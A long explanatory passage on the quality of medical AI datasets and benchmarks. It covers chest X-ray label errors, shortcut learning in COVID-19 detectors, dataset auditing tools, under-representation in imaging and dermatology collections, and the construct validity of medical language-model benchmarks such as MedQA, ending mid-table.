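The two radiologists disagreed about a fifth of the images, mostly because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing or couldn't make out the disease. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from the difficulty of reading a single frontal X-ray, but most of it seems to come from the software. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. The MIMIC-CXR results look similar, though the published counts don't quite add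 up.

Better software could fix many of these mistakes. *CheXbert* describes CheXpert++, a successor to the CheXpert labeller that was first trained on the old labeller's outputs and improved after one more round of training on expert-labelled sentences. But no labeller of this kind can recover a finding that the radiologist did not write down.

### How wrong labels reverse a ranking

Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and 100 of the labels are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with all 100 wrong labels and scores 90%. Now take a model that makes 20 mistakes on the correctly labelled images and repeats 60 of the labeller's 100 mistakes:

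| Model | Matches on 900 correct labels | Matches on 100 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the labeller | 880 | 60 | 94% | 92% |

The model that copies the labeller ranks first, even though it misdiagnoses 80 patients and the perfect model misdiagnoses none. A model that copied all of the labeller's mistakes and made no others would score 100%.

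In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a model's score is (1 − *e*)*a* + *ec*, where *a* is its accuracy on the correctly labelled images and *c* is the share of wrong labels it copies. A flawed model therefore scores higher than a perfect one whenever *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). If 10% of the labels are wrong and the model makes the 20 mistakes above, it outscores the perfect model by copying just over a fifth of the wrong labels.

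Random errors are much less dangerous. If the 100 wrong labels were unrelated to what the images show, a model with a true accuracy of 92% would score about 84% on average, still below the perfect model's 90%. But software that applies fixed rules repeats its mistakes, and some of them correlate with features visible in the images. For example, follow-up reports on heart patients might often fail to mention the enlarged heart, and many of these patients might have pacemakers. A model trained on the resulting labels could learn to treat a pacemaker as a sign of a normal heart, and this would raise its score on test labels with the same errors.

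CheXpert's curators guarded against this by having a panel of five radiologists look at the images and label the 500 examinations in the official test set. A model trained on the software's labels outperformed all three radiologists in the comparison on three of five findings, so noisy labels can be good enough for training. Researchers lose this protection when they make their own test set from the software-labelled images. Rafferty and Rajan complain that studies often test only against automated labels, but they also test only against automated labels in the experiments described below.

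### The COVID-19 image sets of 2020

A model can also score well for the wrong reason even when the labels are correct. In 2020, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays often took the images of infected patients from one source and those of everyone else from another. Suppose all 500 COVID-19 images come from hospital A, which stamps a letter in the corner of its X-rays, and all 500 images of uninfected patients come from hospital B, which does not. A model that uses only the corner of the image scores 100%. At a third hospital that stamps the same letter on every X-ray, the model would label every patient as having COVID-19.

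*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that something like this had happened. The detectors it studied looked accurate but failed on images from new hospitals, because they relied more on confounding features, such as digital watermarks, than on signs of disease. In the same year, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 published studies of machine learning for COVID-19. Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that the review found none with potential for clinical use.

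A model can use clues much less obvious than the stamp in the example. Rafferty and Rajan trained a neural network to tell whether an X-ray came from one of the three collections above or from PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Spain. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The network correctly identified essentially every image from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and about 90% of those from CheXpert. The clues probably include text on the images, scanner types and the way each curator processed the files, though the experiment did not separate these. If a COVID-19 dataset took its sick patients from PadChest's hospital and its healthy ones from ChestX-ray14, a model could get a nearly perfect score by recognizing where each image came from, without learning anything about lungs.

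Shortcuts can also arise without mixing sources. Varoquaux and Cheplygina give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. Some X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show the drain, so a model can learn to detect the treatment. That is useless for diagnosis, because a patient who still needs diagnosing has no drain yet. External validation might not reveal the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and the shortcut would work nearly as well in another hospital's archive.

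### What has changed since

Researchers now know much more about how models behave outside the collection that trained them. The collections themselves are largely the same. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of neural network on each of the four collections and tested them on all four. These are the AUROCs for DenseNet-161, which did best within three of them:

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
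|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| PadChest | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Every model did best on images from the collection it was trained on, and several did no better than chance on other collections. Decision thresholds transferred even worse. One model trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged nearly every patient, whether or not they were ill.

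The direction of Rafferty and Rajan's results is more believable than their size. A model trained on the Boston collection had an AUROC of 0.50 on the Stanford collection, although the two share a labeller and fluid around a lung looks much the same in both cities. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* also tested a CheXpert model and a MIMIC-CXR model on outside data, and found weak but far better AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714. Rafferty and Rajan's results also vary erratically with the type of network. Their CheXpert models scored anywhere from 0.54 to 0.88 on PadChest, and every run used the same random seed. This variation fits poorly with their conclusion that the choice of datasets matters more than the choice of model. The way they prepared the images may have contributed to the collapse in performance.

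### What a curator could have written down

A curator knew about some of these faults or could easily have recorded them, but others were consequences that nobody could know about without running a test.

| Fault | What a curator could record at release | What only a test could show |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads reports | The tool, its version and rules, the sections it searched, and how it treats uncertainty | How often each label is wrong |
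| Reports omit known findings | That the labels come from reports, and which scans are follow-ups | How many visible findings have a negative label |
| Sick and healthy patients come from different sources | The source of every image | Whether models rely on the source |
| Images show treatment | Which patients had a drain or pacemaker at the time | Whether models rely on the device |
| Scanners and processing differ | Scanner type, settings and processing steps | That a model can identify the collection |

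Rafferty and Rajan say that curators of most public collections do not document scanner settings or processing. They want curators to publish this information, along with details of the labelling software. The NIH has not released the reports behind ChestX-ray14, so outsiders can't compare them with the labels, as Rafferty and Rajan did for the other two collections.

But some warnings were there from the start. Wang and colleagues published their error rates for pneumonia and masses in the 2017 paper that introduced the dataset, so anyone choosing a benchmark for detecting masses could have read that the labelling method had found six out of 15. The COVID-19 sets needed even less investigation, because whoever combined two sources knew they had done so. Healthsheet's question about confounding factors would have drawn attention to the problem, provided the person answering it understood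 why combining sources mattered.

### Auditing a dataset before training

Researchers found the watermarks and chest drains by inspecting images and models. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meant to automate part of this work. G-AUDIT examines the training data, whereas most existing methods assess a finished model, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

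G-AUDIT measures the *utility* and *detectability* of each recorded attribute of the data, such as the hospital, the year or the patient's age. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from its input, which may be an image, text or a table. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has both. A model can't use the hospital as a shortcut if it can't tell which hospital an image came from, and a visible stamp doesn't help it predict the label if the stamp appears equally often on images of sick and healthy patients.

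The measure of utility is mutual information, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), the uncertainty about the label *Y* minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. Take 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. Before anyone looks at the hospital, the uncertainty about each patient is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If 80 of the sick patients and 20 of the healthy ones come from hospital A, then knowing the hospital lowers the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, and the utility is 0.28. If all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones come from hospital A, as in the COVID-19 example, the utility is the full bit. If the split is even, it is zero. (The published scores also include an adjustment for chance.)

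To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a model to predict the attribute from the data and compare its predictions with the recorded values. They repeat this with different parts of the dataset held out, so every record contributes. If one hospital has most of the sick patients, a model might predict the hospital from signs of the disease. When the disease causes what the image shows, the researchers therefore train separate models on sick and healthy patients. When the data determine the label instead, separating the groups would create false associations. Among patients who died, for instance, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious illness, even if injury and illness are unrelated in the population.

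The scores don't measure harm directly, so the team added a calibration test. They inserted an artificial marker that any model can detect, varied how closely it followed the label in training, and tested the model on data in which the marker always indicated the wrong label. The resulting drop in AUROC is an approximate worst case for a real attribute with the same utility.

The team applied the tool to three datasets, none of them chest X-rays. The first was a collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions:

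| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture. Its detectability is striking because the team had first resized every image to the same dimensions. The utilities were small, but the worst-case drop in AUROC was about 0.2. That figure is an upper bound for a clinic where the pattern has completely reversed, and few real clinics would be that extreme. Skin colour had no utility, but this doesn't show that the collection has enough patients with dark skin, because the tool measures associations with the label, not which patients are missing.

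In 5,201 excerpts from medical records, used to identify stigmatising language about patients, the writer's clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The last dataset, drawn from MIMIC-III, was used to predict death in intensive care. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. The worst-case drop again reached 0.2 for some attributes. But a missing reading may carry real information, as a missing lactate test does. Drenkow and colleagues accept that a high-scoring attribute can be a legitimate clue, and leave experts to decide whether it is.

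G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it can only test recorded attributes. The team had to exclude skin images with any missing attribute. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a general skin clinic and a cancer clinic, where staff often photographed lesions beside a ruler. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer, but G-AUDIT would list "ruler" as a risk only if the metadata included a column for rulers. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have detected the watermarks and chest drains automatically, but this is true only if the dataset recorded which images contained them.

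An earlier version of the method, described in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in images. Another tool, AEquity (Gulamali, 2025), checks for bias against underrepresented groups. Researchers have used it on a chest X-ray dataset, according to Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*.

Poor documentation therefore weakens audits as well as datasheets. Rafferty and Rajan could not compare results by age or sex on MIMIC-CXR because they had neither for its patients. One column naming the source of each image would have been enough to make the COVID-19 datasets of 2020 easy to audit. To audit for chest drains, someone would first have to go through the X-rays and note which ones show a drain.

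## Imaging competitions and skin photographs: whom the data represent

G-AUDIT looks for patterns among the patients in a dataset, so it can't show who is missing. That requires comparing the dataset with an outside population, as *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) does for imaging competitions. In these competitions, organisers release labelled scans, teams submit algorithms or results, and the organisers rank the submissions on a test set. Other researchers often reuse the data as a benchmark long afterwards.

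The audit covers 458 tasks from 241 competitions that ran between 2018 and 2023. A task is a problem with its own leaderboard, and one competition can include several. Two screeners from a team of thirty independently examined each competition's websites, papers and design documents, and a senior screener settled disagreements. "Not reported" means that the screeners could not find the information in public sources, though the organisers may have had it.

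### Measuring representation

About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, followed by China (16%), Germany (13%), and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (10% each). To put such figures in proportion, Reinke and colleagues computed a *representation ratio*, which is a group's share of the data divided by its share of a reference population. A ratio above 1 means that the group is overrepresented. For geography, their reference was the world population in 2020:

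| Continent | Share of world population | Share of tasks using its data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% | 15.9 |
| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% | 7.91 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.35 |
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% | 0.48 |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% | 0.06 |

For North America, 75.3 divided by 4.7 is about 16. For Africa, 1.0 divided by 17.2 is about 0.06, so African data appear about a seventeenth as often as the continent's population would suggest. (North America here seems to mean the United States and Canada, whose combined share of the world's population is about 4.7%.)

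The ratios are too high because one task can use data from several places, so the shares of tasks add up to 184%. If every task used data from every continent, North America would have a ratio of 100/4.7, or 21, and even Africa would have nearly 6. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% lowers North America's ratio to just under 9 and Africa's to 0.03, but North America's is still roughly 275 times Africa's. The ratios also count tasks, not patients, so a task with ten German patients and 1,000 American ones counts once for each country.

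The team did rescale the shares when it compared types of scan. Among tasks that used MRI, CT or ultrasound, MRI made up 58%, compared with 13% of such scans in clinical use, a ratio of 4.4. The ratio for ultrasound was 0.16. The clinical figures come from 2016 scanning rates for older adults in the United States, and the team calls this comparison illustrative.

### The right reference population

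World population is a sensible reference for asking whose illnesses the field works on, but not for judging a model that only one country will use. If a hospital group in Ohio wants a model to read chest scans, the absence of African data may not matter much. The relevant population is Ohio patients who get chest scans, and they are older and sicker than Ohioans in general. An all-American dataset could in principle match them perfectly.

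The competition data are probably far from representative, because the median task drew on a single medical centre. Users would also struggle to check how well the data match their own patients. Only 30% of tasks reported how many patients were male and female. Ages were described in enough detail in 5% of tasks, while another 26% gave partial information such as the mean. Screeners found no criteria for selecting cases in 49% of tasks and no information about the scanners or other devices in 43%.

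Only 19% of tasks came with an adequate explanation of how the organisers had split the data. This matters because "representative" in machine learning may describe only how well a subset matches the dataset it came from, as *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out. A random split of one hospital's scans produces a test set that represents that hospital's scans very well but may not represent scans from other hospitals.

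A dataset's country of origin is also only a rough guide to whether a model trained on it will work elsewhere. *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a team from Brazil that came third in a 2017 competition to estimate children's bone age from American X-rays. The team then tested its model on patients at its own hospital. The article calls the results favourable but gives no figures. By contrast, Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray models lost much of their accuracy when moved from one American collection to another.

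### Five patients in a hundred

Even with the right reference population, a dataset can be representative in two ways that conflict. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a *miniature*, in which every group has the same share as in the population, from *coverage*, in which every relevant group is present whatever its share. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and found that 61% used the idea of coverage and 14% used the miniature.

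A miniature may contain too few people from a small group to measure how well a model works for them. Suppose a test set has 100 patients, close to the median of 102 in the competition audit, and five of them belong to one ethnic group, the same share as in the population. A model makes the right diagnosis for 80% of patients in this group and 80% of everyone else:

| Patients | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
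|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| Everyone else | 76 of 95 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce a range that contains the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples. These intervals use Wilson's method. For an accuracy *p* on *n* patients, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

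The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for such small groups. Here it would give a range of 45% to 115%.

So the model may work equally well for both groups, or it may be much worse for the small one. If its true accuracy for that group were only 60%, it would still get at least four of the five right about one time in three. Conversely, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get three or fewer right about one time in four, and might look biased when it was not.

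*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that a group of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap. For example, two correct answers out of five would fall just short of statistically significant evidence that a group's accuracy was below 80% (one-sided p ≈ 0.058). *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) likewise cautions that a real disparity in a small group can fail to reach statistical significance. Researchers who find no significant difference for a group of five have therefore learned almost nothing about whether a real difference exists.

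Adding patients from the group makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the width of a confidence interval typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 62 patients, and to within five points roughly 250. If the test set is a miniature of the population and the group makes up 5% of it, the whole set would need about 1,200 or 4,900 patients.

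These figures are for accuracy. The share of ill patients a model detects can be estimated only from the ill patients, and a group of 250 may include very few. The mortality data in *One Size Fits None* (2025) had 3,099 test patients but only 359 deaths, and the confidence intervals for many of the smaller groups were still wide.

Curators can deliberately include more patients from small groups, but this distorts the overall score. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the majority and 70% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. It would score 80% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, but its accuracy in the population would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70%, or 89%. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the results if they know which group each patient belongs to and how common each group is. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that included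 extra Black, Hispanic and young adult participants, then weighted the data to match the US population.

### Permission to combine datasets

Researchers can also get more patients from a small group by combining several datasets, but only if their licences allow it. Reinke and colleagues examined whether researchers could obtain competition data without unnecessary barriers, and whether the terms and documentation let them reuse it. These criteria come from the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable together with other data and software) and reusable.

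Although 81% of the datasets were public, only 41% of tasks used an unambiguous licence. Among the 398 tasks whose licensing the team could interpret, 80% had some inconsistency. This is a strict count, because it includes cases where a restrictive licence came with a requirement to register, which is often reasonable for patient data. Other problems were more serious. In 20% of tasks, different sources gave different licences for the same data, and in 16% the team could find no licence. Another 8% declared a licence for data that was no longer available to download.

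In 18% of tasks, the licence prohibited "derivatives", and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as one. Combining datasets may also bring together licences with incompatible terms. The team describes its categories as observations, not legal rulings, because the law differs between countries.

FAIR data can still be unrepresentative. Scans from one hospital in Boston could satisfy all four principles, while data from a clinic in Malawi that requires approval for each request might be less accessible but include patients missing from all other datasets.

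### A million skin photographs

Combining datasets doesn't help if they all lack the same patients. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 public collections of skin images, with 1,135,082 images left after removing duplicates. More than 70% of these come from two collections: Derm1M, gathered from educational material on the web, and the images from a 2024 skin cancer competition.

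Most images lacked basic metadata, and skin type was missing most often. Dermatologists commonly classify skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale skin that burns easily) to type VI (the darkest skin, which rarely burns). The team estimated missing values with a model, which raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points. This means that at most 2.9% of the images, or about 33,000, had one originally.

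With the estimates included, the atlas looks like this:

| Group | Share of images | Share of reference population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin types V and VI | 5.8% | 43.8% | 0.13 |
| Children (under 18) | 3.0% | 31.2% | 0.10 |

The reference is the team's estimate of who visits dermatologists worldwide, based on outpatient records, study cohorts and global population statistics. As with the competitions, a different use would call for a different reference. Many of the collections exist to detect skin cancer, which is rare in children, and Gröger and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap. The focus on cancer doesn't excuse the shortage of images of eczema, a common childhood condition, on darker skin.

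These are also shares of images, not patients. The 2024 competition supplied 401,059 small tiles cut from whole-body photographs, so one person could contribute many of them.

The team found that newer collections mostly repeat what older ones contain. They represented each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar lists, and measured how far each year's images were from earlier ones. They then compared this distance with the distance they would get by redrawing old images at random. In recent years the two distances were close, except in 2024, when the whole-body tiles were added. Some collections were near copies of each other, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other may report an internal validation as an external one.

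### Do the unlabelled images hide more diversity?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled images, which are the majority, do not contain a much larger share of children or people with dark skin. Children made up 2.8% of the images with a recorded age and 3.0% of the whole atlas after the team filled in the missing ages. The distribution of skin types also changed little.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team trained its models on the labelled images and then applied them to the rest. Uncertain predictions from such models tend towards what was common in training, so the estimates can resemble the labelled images even if the unlabelled ones are different. For age, the team used ridge regression, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average and so would predict adult ages for some children.

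How much this matters depends on the models' accuracy, which varied a lot. The team tested its skin-type model on two collections kept out of the first stage of training. On a Stanford collection, the model's F1 score, averaged over skin types, was 0.76, against 0.38 for guessing. On smartphone photographs from Brazil, it was 0.29, against 0.20 for guessing. Most mistakes were between neighbouring types, but mistaking type IV for type V, or the reverse, moves an image into or out of the dark-skin group.

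Suppose 14% of all the images show dark skin, and the model recognises 30% of these and wrongly adds 2% of the others. It would label 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 2%, or about 5.9%, of the images as dark skin, almost exactly what the atlas shows, but miss more than 90,000 images of dark skin. These error rates are invented, and the model may well be better, but agreement with the labelled images can't rule them out.

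Dark skin is almost certainly scarce in these collections, although the 5.8% figure may be too low. For dark skin to make up 43.8% of the atlas, in line with the reference, the model would have to miss at least 87% of the images that show it, which is hard to believe given the Stanford result.

The team also compared the model with five dermatologists on 150 images and found that the dermatologists agreed with the model more than with each other. This is useful evidence that the estimates are reasonable for individual images, but 150 chosen images can't show how common dark skin is among a million. If dermatologists labelled a random sample of 1,000 unlabelled images, they could estimate a share of about 6% to within 1.5 percentage points without relying on the model.

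### Known gaps and missing patients

Better documentation would replace these estimates with facts, and standards for recording such attributes already exist. But documentation would not add photographs of dark skin. Bringing the atlas up to the reference share by adding images would take about 770,000 new ones. Testing requires far less data, because a benchmark needs enough patients from each group but doesn't have to match the population's proportions. A few hundred patients with dark skin would be enough to measure a model's accuracy for them fairly well, though probably not for each disease separately.

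One of the experts interviewed for Healthsheet thought an unrepresentative dataset was acceptable if its limits were known. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard say that a small, unrepresentative dataset can be good enough for some purposes, and that stating its limits may sometimes be more sensible than naming a target population. For example, 200 photographs of dark skin could disprove a claim that a model works on all skin types, even though they don't represent any country's patients.

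PASSION, one of the collections in the atlas, would be less useful if it were more like the average dataset. Its 4,145 images come from a project on children's skin disease in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania, and show common conditions such as eczema and scabies. They represent the world's dermatology patients very poorly, but Gröger and colleagues describe the part of the atlas for children with the darkest skin as "effectively empty", and all of PASSION makes up only 0.4% of the atlas's 1.1 million images.

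This defence works for a single dataset if users respect its limits, which users of the Pima diabetes data often didn't. It is less convincing for a whole field. If all 29 skin collections had accurate datasheets, and 28 of them listed mostly light-skinned adults, each collection could be acceptable for some purpose, but a doctor in Malawi looking for a benchmark would still have only one to choose from.

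## Medical language-model benchmarks: whether the test measures clinical ability

The skin collections contained patients whom researchers could compare with a population. Most benchmarks for medical language models consist of questions or tasks instead, so the work the model does has to resemble clinical practice. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. They found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks made from medical exams and 40% used hospital data. The most popular benchmark was MedQA, a set of exam questions.

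### Exams, conversations and task suites

MedQA (2021) has 61,097 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in several countries. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the best treatment. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so a computer can mark the test without medical judgement.

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, a model reads a conversation with a patient or health worker and writes the next reply. Most of the 5,000 conversations are artificial. For each one, physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points, and a second language model checks which criteria the reply meets.

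Suppose a user describes chest pain. The criteria might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for suggesting that the user can wait until morning. A reply that recommends an ambulance but adds that waiting until morning would probably be fine scores 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. A reply that only asks how long the pain has lasted scores 33%. This ranking depends on the weights the physicians chose, and whether it is right is a medical judgement.

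MedHELM (2025), from Stanford, is a suite of benchmarks for clinical decisions, note-writing, communication with patients, research and administration. Some of the benchmarks use real hospital records. Because they use different metrics, MedHELM ranks models by how often each one beats another on the same benchmark. The first two results below come from *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and the third comes from MedHELM's developers.

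| Benchmark | What the score means | A result published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-4o: 85% |
| HealthBench | Share of available points earned | o3: 60% |
| MedHELM | Share of head-to-head comparisons won | DeepSeek R1: 66% |

These percentages are not comparable with each other, and newer models have replaced all three. In 2025 the best scores on MedQA's American questions passed 95%, which leaves little room to tell leading models apart. HealthBench had more room, with OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring 67% that August. A model's win rate can't be compared over time, because it falls when stronger models join the list, even if the model's answers stay the same.

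The three benchmarks also differ in what their documentation covers. Chen and colleagues published a full assessment of an unnamed benchmark whose details and total score match MedQA's. Its documentation names the exams, links to the sources and provides code and baseline results. Two doctors checked that the accompanying textbooks covered enough to answer the questions. The documentation doesn't list the diseases or specialties the questions cover, and it has no discussion of limitations or contamination.

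OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and criteria, along with a comparison between the marking model and physicians. MedHELM's developers describe each benchmark's task and metric, but outsiders can't inspect some of the hospital records because they are private. An advantage of keeping records offline is that they are unlikely to end up in a model's training text.

### Contamination

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, and MedQA's questions and answers have been online for years, so a model may have memorised some of the answers. This would inflate its score, as the duplicated records did in the Kaggle dataset.

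To help keep test questions out of training data, curators can encrypt them, release them only to approved users, or add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that marks the file for exclusion from training. They can also search public training text for phrases from the test. But a canary string works only if developers look for it, and many companies don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

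Contamination therefore differs from most facts in a datasheet because it can vary from one model to the next. A curator can record where the questions came from and what precautions the team took, but whether the questions are in a model's training data depends on how someone else trained that model, possibly years later.

### MedCheck's 46 criteria

Chen and colleagues developed MedCheck to assess medical language-model benchmarks. They searched for work published between January 2018 and July 2025, found 482 candidates and narrowed them to 56 benchmarks. MedCheck divides benchmark development into five stages with 46 criteria in total. Each criterion is scored 0 if unmet, 1 if partly met and 2 if fully met, so the maximum score is 92.

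| Stage | Criteria | Average score | Common faults among the 56 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 75% | 50% follow no formal medical standard, such as a standard list of disease codes; 45% leave out safety and fairness |
| Data | 11 | 75% | 88% fail to address contamination; 66% are insufficiently diverse or representative; 55% have no clear audit or expert review |
| Technical methods | 8 | 52% | 91% don't test how models handle uncertainty; 89% don't test whether small changes to the input alter the answer |
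| Validity | 6 | 49% | Only one offers evidence that its scores relate to clinical performance |
| Documentation and upkeep | 9 | 66% | 80% have no clear maintenance plan; 39% specify no licence |

GPT-4o with web search generated a proposed score and explanation for every criterion, based on each benchmark's paper and documentation. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then checked the evidence and set the final scores. They used only public material, gave 0 where information was missing, and chose the lower score in borderline cases.

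MedCheck largely measures documentation. A curator who searched carefully for contamination but didn't report it would get 0 for that criterion. That score is reasonable from a user's point of view, because users can't rely on an undisclosed check. But "88% fail to address contamination" doesn't mean 88% of the benchmarks are contaminated.

The 88% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results, in which 45% of benchmarks didn't mention contamination, 48% dealt with it partly and only 7% dealt with it fully. The failure rate is 45% if only the benchmarks that didn't mention contamination count as failures, and 93% if those that dealt with it partly also count.

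Chen and colleagues scored diversity by counting the disease categories and medical departments each benchmark covered, and gave full marks to those above the average of 21.8%. If every benchmark doubled its coverage, the average would double too and no mark would change. The criterion also penalises a good benchmark that deliberately covers only skin disease. The finding that 66% of the benchmarks are insufficiently diverse or representative therefore partly reflects how they compare with each other, rather than whether they cover enough for their purpose.

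### How reliable the scores are

Only one of the three researchers scored each benchmark, except for five that all three scored independently. Their agreement on those five was good (Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but five is fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks. The researchers met weekly to settle scores that one of them had marked as uncertain, which would not catch mistakes in scores they were confident about.

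The researchers also saw the language model's scores before they gave their own. Chen and colleagues argue that people miss things in long documentation, so a model that finds the relevant passages makes the results more accurate. That is plausible when the model finds a passage that someone can check, but less reassuring when it finds nothing, because a tired researcher may not look again. Having someone score a random sample of benchmarks without the model's help would have shown how much its suggestions affected the scores.

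Adding up the points has the same problem as counting answers in a Healthsheet. The six validity criteria are worth 12 of the 92 points, so a benchmark with no evidence of validity but full marks elsewhere would score 80, or 87%. Publication in a peer-reviewed venue earns as many points as evidence that scores on the benchmark relate to clinical performance.

Chen and colleagues tried to show that benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores measure clinical ability better. They tested three models on three benchmarks and on 100 published clinical cases. Results on BRIDGE, the benchmark with the highest MedCheck score, had a correlation of 0.995 with results on the clinical cases, against 0.946 for MedQA and 0.932 for the benchmark with the lowest MedCheck score. But each correlation is based on only three models, and all three benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a tie for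 first place on BRIDGE. The differences between the correlations are far too small to show that MedCheck identifies better tests.

A second comparison, with a test of medical safety, has the same weakness. In it, OpenAI's o3 scored 16% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 80%. This gap looks more like an error in running or scoring the test than a real decline in ability. Chen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

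MedCheck is more useful as a checklist than as a total score. It gives MedQA 17 out of 22 for data but only 2 out of 12 for validity, and a user learns much more from those two scores than from the overall 55%.

### Construct validity and the depression questionnaire

Nobody can measure clinical reasoning directly, as one measures a temperature. Alaa and colleagues compare the problem to one that psychologists have worked on since the 1950s. The Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire, is useful only if its scores reflect depression. Psychologists have tested this in several ways:

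- Criterion validity: whether scores agree with something outside the test, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a later depressive episode.
- Content validity: whether the questions cover the whole condition. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, but left out agitation.
- Construct validity in the narrow sense: whether differences in scores come from differences in depression, so that scores agree with other measures of depression and not with measures of unrelated traits.

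Psychologists now generally treat all of these as evidence on the single question of whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A MedQA score might support the conclusion that a model knows a lot of medicine, but not that it can diagnose patients. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

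### Testing MedQA against hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA against real data from a large academic medical centre. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and searched doctors' notes for patients whose assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They matched each question with ten such cases, then compared how well seven models did on the questions and on the cases.

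| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matching questions it got right | Cases matching questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
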